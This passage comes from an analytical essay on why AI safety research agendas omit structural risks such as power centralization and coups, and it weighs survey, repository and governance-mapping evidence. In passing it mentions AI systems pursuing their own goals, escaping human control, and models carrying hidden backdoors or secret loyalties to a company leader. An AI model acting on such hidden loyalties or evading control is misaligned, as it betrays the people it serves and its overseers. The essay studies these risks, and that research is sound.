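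People who classify AI risks, rather than list research problems, usually consider more than malfunctions. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects such classifications, and by March 2026 it had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Slattery and colleagues attributed 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to people, and they found intentional and unintentional harms equally common, at 35 per cent each. In about a fifth of cases, the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI. The frameworks rarely explained such interactions, although many structural risks arise from them.

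Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Power centralization and competitive dynamics are both subdomains of socioeconomic and environmental harm. More than 75 per cent of the frameworks cover that domain, and more than 75 per cent cover failures of AI systems themselves. They thought socioeconomic harm was so well covered that they hoped their review would reduce duplication.

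These figures probably overstate the attention paid to power. A framework counts towards the 75 per cent even if the only harm it mentions from this domain is data centres' electricity use. The power centralization subdomain also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is a different problem from a coup. The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, so the average subdomain appears in about a third of the frameworks, or roughly 25. If power centralization is typical, most frameworks omit it. The collection excludes documents about a single category of risk, so a report devoted to coups would not count.

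### A preference for problems ready for experiments

If authors choose problems that researchers can test, structural risks should enter the lists as people find experiments for them, starting with the risks closest to existing machine learning research.

The work of 2025 and 2026 largely follows this pattern, with research on secret loyalties and verification much further along than research on keeping institutions dependent on people. The pattern also holds for ARCHES and the list by Leech and colleagues, which didn't require problems to be ready and gave structural subjects more space than the 2016 and 2021 lists did.

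But authors have not applied the preference evenly. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues was ready for use in 2013, yet the 2016 list ignored competition. Anwar and colleagues included biological weapons although studies of them were inconclusive. Hendrycks and colleagues included AI systems that seek power as an unintended goal, although this danger was largely theoretical in 2021.

A problem that was hard to study could therefore still be listed if authors already considered it part of AI safety. How easy a problem was to study seems to have mattered most for subjects at the edge of the field, where a good experiment could show sceptics that they belonged.

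### The need for many authors to agree

A list with many authors can include only what they are all willing to sign. If that is why the lists left structural risk out, larger and more varied groups should turn out to have written less about it and to have dropped the most divisive subjects first.

An Anthropic co-founder recalls that the 2016 list was a way to build consensus, which directly supports this explanation. Small groups also wrote the most detailed accounts of structural risk. ARCHES had two authors and the coup report had three.

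The number of authors doesn't reliably predict how much a list covers structural risk. The 2021 list, written by four people, contains less about corporate power than the 2024 survey, which had dozens of authors. More than 100 people contributed to the first Singapore Consensus, and the second edition, which wasn't written by a small group either, contained more about gradual disempowerment.

Agreement may depend more on who would be blamed. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a culprit, so officials and companies can discuss it without accusing one another. In a power grab, the culprit is likely to be a head of state or the head of an AI company, and government officials and company staff both took part in the Singapore meeting. This would explain why the 2026 edition covers gradual disempowerment but not coups. The explanation is only an inference from the result, and showing that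 anybody objected would require drafts or minutes.

### A belief that these risks are less severe

Authors might have left structural risks out because they thought technical failures would do more harm. The best available test of this explanation is a Delphi study, in which panelists answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains in the MIT repository. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.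 More than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy would each count as catastrophic.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Experts who claimed relevant knowledge | Mean severity (1 to 5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
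|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The category is therefore only partly about technical failure. AI pursuing its own goals is the closest match to the alignment problems in the lists.

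Power centralization and competitive dynamics were both among the five risks with the highest mean severity. AI pursuing its own goals and lack of robustness were not. Robustness was one of the four areas of the 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues. The differences are small, though. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a catastrophe runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for power centralization and from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities. The study gives no sign that experts thought structural risks clearly less severe than technical ones, but it doesn't show that structural risks are worse.

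Specialists may overrate their own subject, which would distort ratings that come only from them. A separate question avoided this problem by letting the whole panel choose the risks that concerned them most, up to three of the 24. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent of the experts, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent) and ahead of dangerous capabilities (21.6 per cent).

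### What the Delphi study can't settle

The panel was not a random sample. Of the 826 people Saeri and colleagues invited directly or through colleagues' nominations and could track, 163 completed the survey. Other experts volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer, which would tend to raise every estimate. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do.

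The choice of panelists could also affect the ranking. More than half claimed expertise in governance failure, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. A panel of only machine learning researchers, who write most problem lists, might have ranked power centralization lower.

The period to 2030 captures the harm from a cyberattack better than the harm from a slow loss of influence. Suppose a government starts to automate its civil service in 2028 and no longer needs its citizens' cooperation by 2045. An expert who expected this and considered it the worst outcome could still have rated the harm by 2030 as minor. A longer period might have moved structural risks up the ranking, though it would also have allowed more time for AI systems to escape human control.

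The scale rates the breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover as "severe", its fourth level, and reserves the fifth for a global collapse of democracy or authoritarian lock-in. A coup in one country might therefore not count as a catastrophe, while a financial loss of $100 billion would. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths, rather than one million.

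The study also came nine years after the 2016 list and about a year after the 2024 survey, so it can't show what their authors believed when they wrote them. Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall, who led the 2024 list on technical governance, both contributed to the study, but the published results don't link answers to names. Some researchers wrote both problem lists and papers on structural risk, which is better evidence that at least some list authors took these dangers seriously.

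Disagreement about how severe a danger is can't be enough to keep it off a list. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks without historical precedents, including power centralization and AI pursuing its own goals, yet general lists have always included the problem of AI with the wrong goals.

A researcher could also think power centralization is severe but leave it out because she doesn't know how to address it. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work. Their results count against the belief that structural risks matter less, but are compatible with a preference for problems that researchers know how to study.

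### A division of labour with governance research

Technical researchers may have assumed that lawyers, economists and political scientists would handle structural risks. Amodei gave a version of this reason in 2016. If this division of labour worked, the people who study and write rules for AI would cover what the technical lists leave out.

Governance researchers did cover some structural risks, from Dafoe's 2018 agenda to Forethought's work on coups. Power concentration gets less attention in laws and policy documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) extended an earlier mapping of such documents to more than 1,000, drawn from AGORA, a collection kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

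In the MIT AI Risk Repository, a language model rated how well each document covered the 24 subdomains. Power centralization was among the five that the fewest documents covered. The five that the most documents covered were security weaknesses, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Robustness, security and transparency are also standard subjects in the technical lists, so these documents and the technical lists tend to cover the same subjects instead of dividing them up.

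The ratings give only a rough picture. Most of the documents are American, and many are proposals that never became law. The language model also tended to find coverage where there was none if a document used governance vocabulary, which may have raised governance failure's rank.

The African documents that Iluobe and Selvan studied suggest the same conclusion, although Kenya's national strategy was a partial exception because it treated the power of technology platforms as a challenge for government.

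These documents are weak evidence about governance research, because a law can omit a subject that scholars have studied for years. Governments also have little reason to write a strategy that treats them as the danger. But the documents do show that technical researchers and officials can both leave the subject out. Researchers at the MIT repository suggest that policy documents may favour risks for which technical or legal frameworks already exist. If so, officials may be waiting for methods from technical researchers, who expect officials to deal with the problem.

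A division of labour also can't justify leaving out work that needs machine learning expertise. A constitutional lawyer can decide who should be allowed to command an AI army, but she can't inspect the army's models for a secret loyalty.

### The interests of employers and funders

An AI company has a reason to prefer research on faulty systems to research on its own power. If this preference influenced the lists, we should expect authors whom AI companies employ or fund to write less than other authors about corporate power and about leaders who misuse AI.

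Some of the evidence fits the explanation that industry ties kept the subject off the lists. The 2016 list, written mostly by researchers at Google Brain or OpenAI, left it out. Academics had a large part in the 2024 survey, which gave corporate power its own heading, and an independent organisation wrote the coup report. But Anthropic's own documents fit the explanation poorly, because they address power grabs by AI companies, including Anthropic. A company may benefit from publishing such documents, but they show that the subject is not taboo.

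Academic computer scientists often receive money from companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's. They examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies.

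This shows that companies had an opportunity to influence researchers, but not that they used it or that the funding affected any problem list. Even if funded researchers wrote less about power, the money might not be the cause. In an invented group of 100 researchers, 60 run experiments and a fifth of them write about power, while the other 40 study institutions and half of them write about power. Companies mostly fund those who run experiments because they want help with their products, so funded researchers would write about power less often even if the money had no influence on them.

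| Invented researchers | Funded by companies | Not funded by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Run experiments | 45, of whom 9 write about power | 15, of whom 3 write about power |
| Study institutions | 10, of whom 5 write about power | 30, of whom 15 write about power |
| Total | 55, of whom 14 write about power (25%) | 45, of whom 18 write about power (40%) |

Funded researchers are much less likely than unfunded ones to write about power, but funding did not change what anyone wrote about. Within each group, funded and unfunded researchers write about power equally often. Finding an effect of funding would require comparing researchers with similar skills and interests, or checking whether the same people changed subjects after they received money.

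Influence can also work without pressure. A student may avoid research on corporate power because she expects nobody to fund it, and a company may affect what counts as a normal problem by hiring many of the people in the field. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that large technology firms influence which issues policymakers prioritize. Similar influence on the lists is plausible, but the evidence so far does not establish it.

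### The case for a narrow list

Even if these explanations account for why the lists left structural risk out, leaving it out could still be right. A problem list is useful when a reader can take a problem from it and make progress. Most lists' readers know how to train models, design tests and analyse results, but few know how coups fail or why governments extend voting rights. They may write a hundred competent papers in response to a page about robustness and none in response to a page about the future of the state.

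Vague problems can also attract bad work. Suppose a list includes the problem of preventing gradual disempowerment, and a student responds with a benchmark of 500 questions about democracy for chatbots. The benchmark is easy to score, so developers start to report their results. The president with the obedient army could then buy a system that scored 98 per cent. The score would measure the system's answers about democracy, not whether anyone could refuse the president's orders, and it could make people less careful.

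Some evidence from the Delphi study supports this view. One expert called power centralization "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone". Saeri and colleagues concluded that safeguards built into models can't resolve such problems. They assigned them more to competition policy, labour protection and other governance arrangements than to developers' safety teams. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, their summary for general readers in the MIT AI Risk Repository, is milder and recommends such measures alongside technical solutions.

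Researchers may also trust a narrow list more than a broad one. The 2016 list persuaded some sceptics because it avoided speculation, and a section on dictatorship might have put them off. Specialists can publish their own agendas, as they did in 2025 and 2026, without asking every machine learning researcher to endorse their politics.

### Lists as maps of what matters

The reply is that readers use a list to learn which dangers are important as well as to find a task, and some titles encourage this. A newcomer who reads *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* could reasonably conclude that a danger missing from it is not a global priority. Funders may draw the same conclusion, and they can fund lawyers and political scientists as easily as programmers.

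The evidence for this effect is indirect. The 2024 survey is written for newcomers and the second Singapore Consensus includes a policy guide, which shows that their authors expect people to use the lists to navigate the field. Neither shows how many readers take an omission as a judgement, or how many would have worked on structural risks if a list had included them.

A narrow list can still include a one-page note that names each omitted danger, gives the reason for the omission, and cites a work that covers it in detail. The 2016 list and the 2024 survey both did part of this. Adding such a note would not require including weak research.

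The case for narrow lists is also stronger for some structural risks than for others. Machine learning researchers can contribute a great deal to finding a loyalty that a chief executive has hidden in a model, or to proving that a company kept an agreement to slow down, but little to deciding how a state should raise revenue when few people earn wages. Their skills are a reason to include the first two problems. The 2021 and 2024 lists could have covered hidden loyalties by adding only a sentence or two to their passages on backdoors, saying that the attacker might run the company.

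### How firmly the evidence supports each explanation

| Explanation | Support | Evidence that could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for problems ready for experiments | Strong, but incomplete | General lists that still omit power grabs after good experiments exist |
| Need for agreement | Moderate for 2016, speculative for 2026 | Drafts, minutes and comments from contributors |
| Definitions that fix on malfunction | Strong for 2016, weak for later lists | Evidence of whether the authors chose the definition or the problems first |
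| Division of labour | Moderate as a motive, weak as a justification | A systematic review of governance research |
| Belief that the risks are less severe | Weak for recent lists, untested for 2016 | A survey of the lists' own authors, over several decades instead of five years |
| Interests of employers and funders | Plausible but unproven | Researchers' subjects before and after they received company money |

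The preference for experiments and the need for agreement are hard to separate as explanations, because sceptics accept a problem more readily when it comes with an experiment. Researchers can already run experiments on secret loyalties, which may help distinguish the two. If the next general lists still leave out power grabs, a shortage of experiments will no longer be a good explanation.
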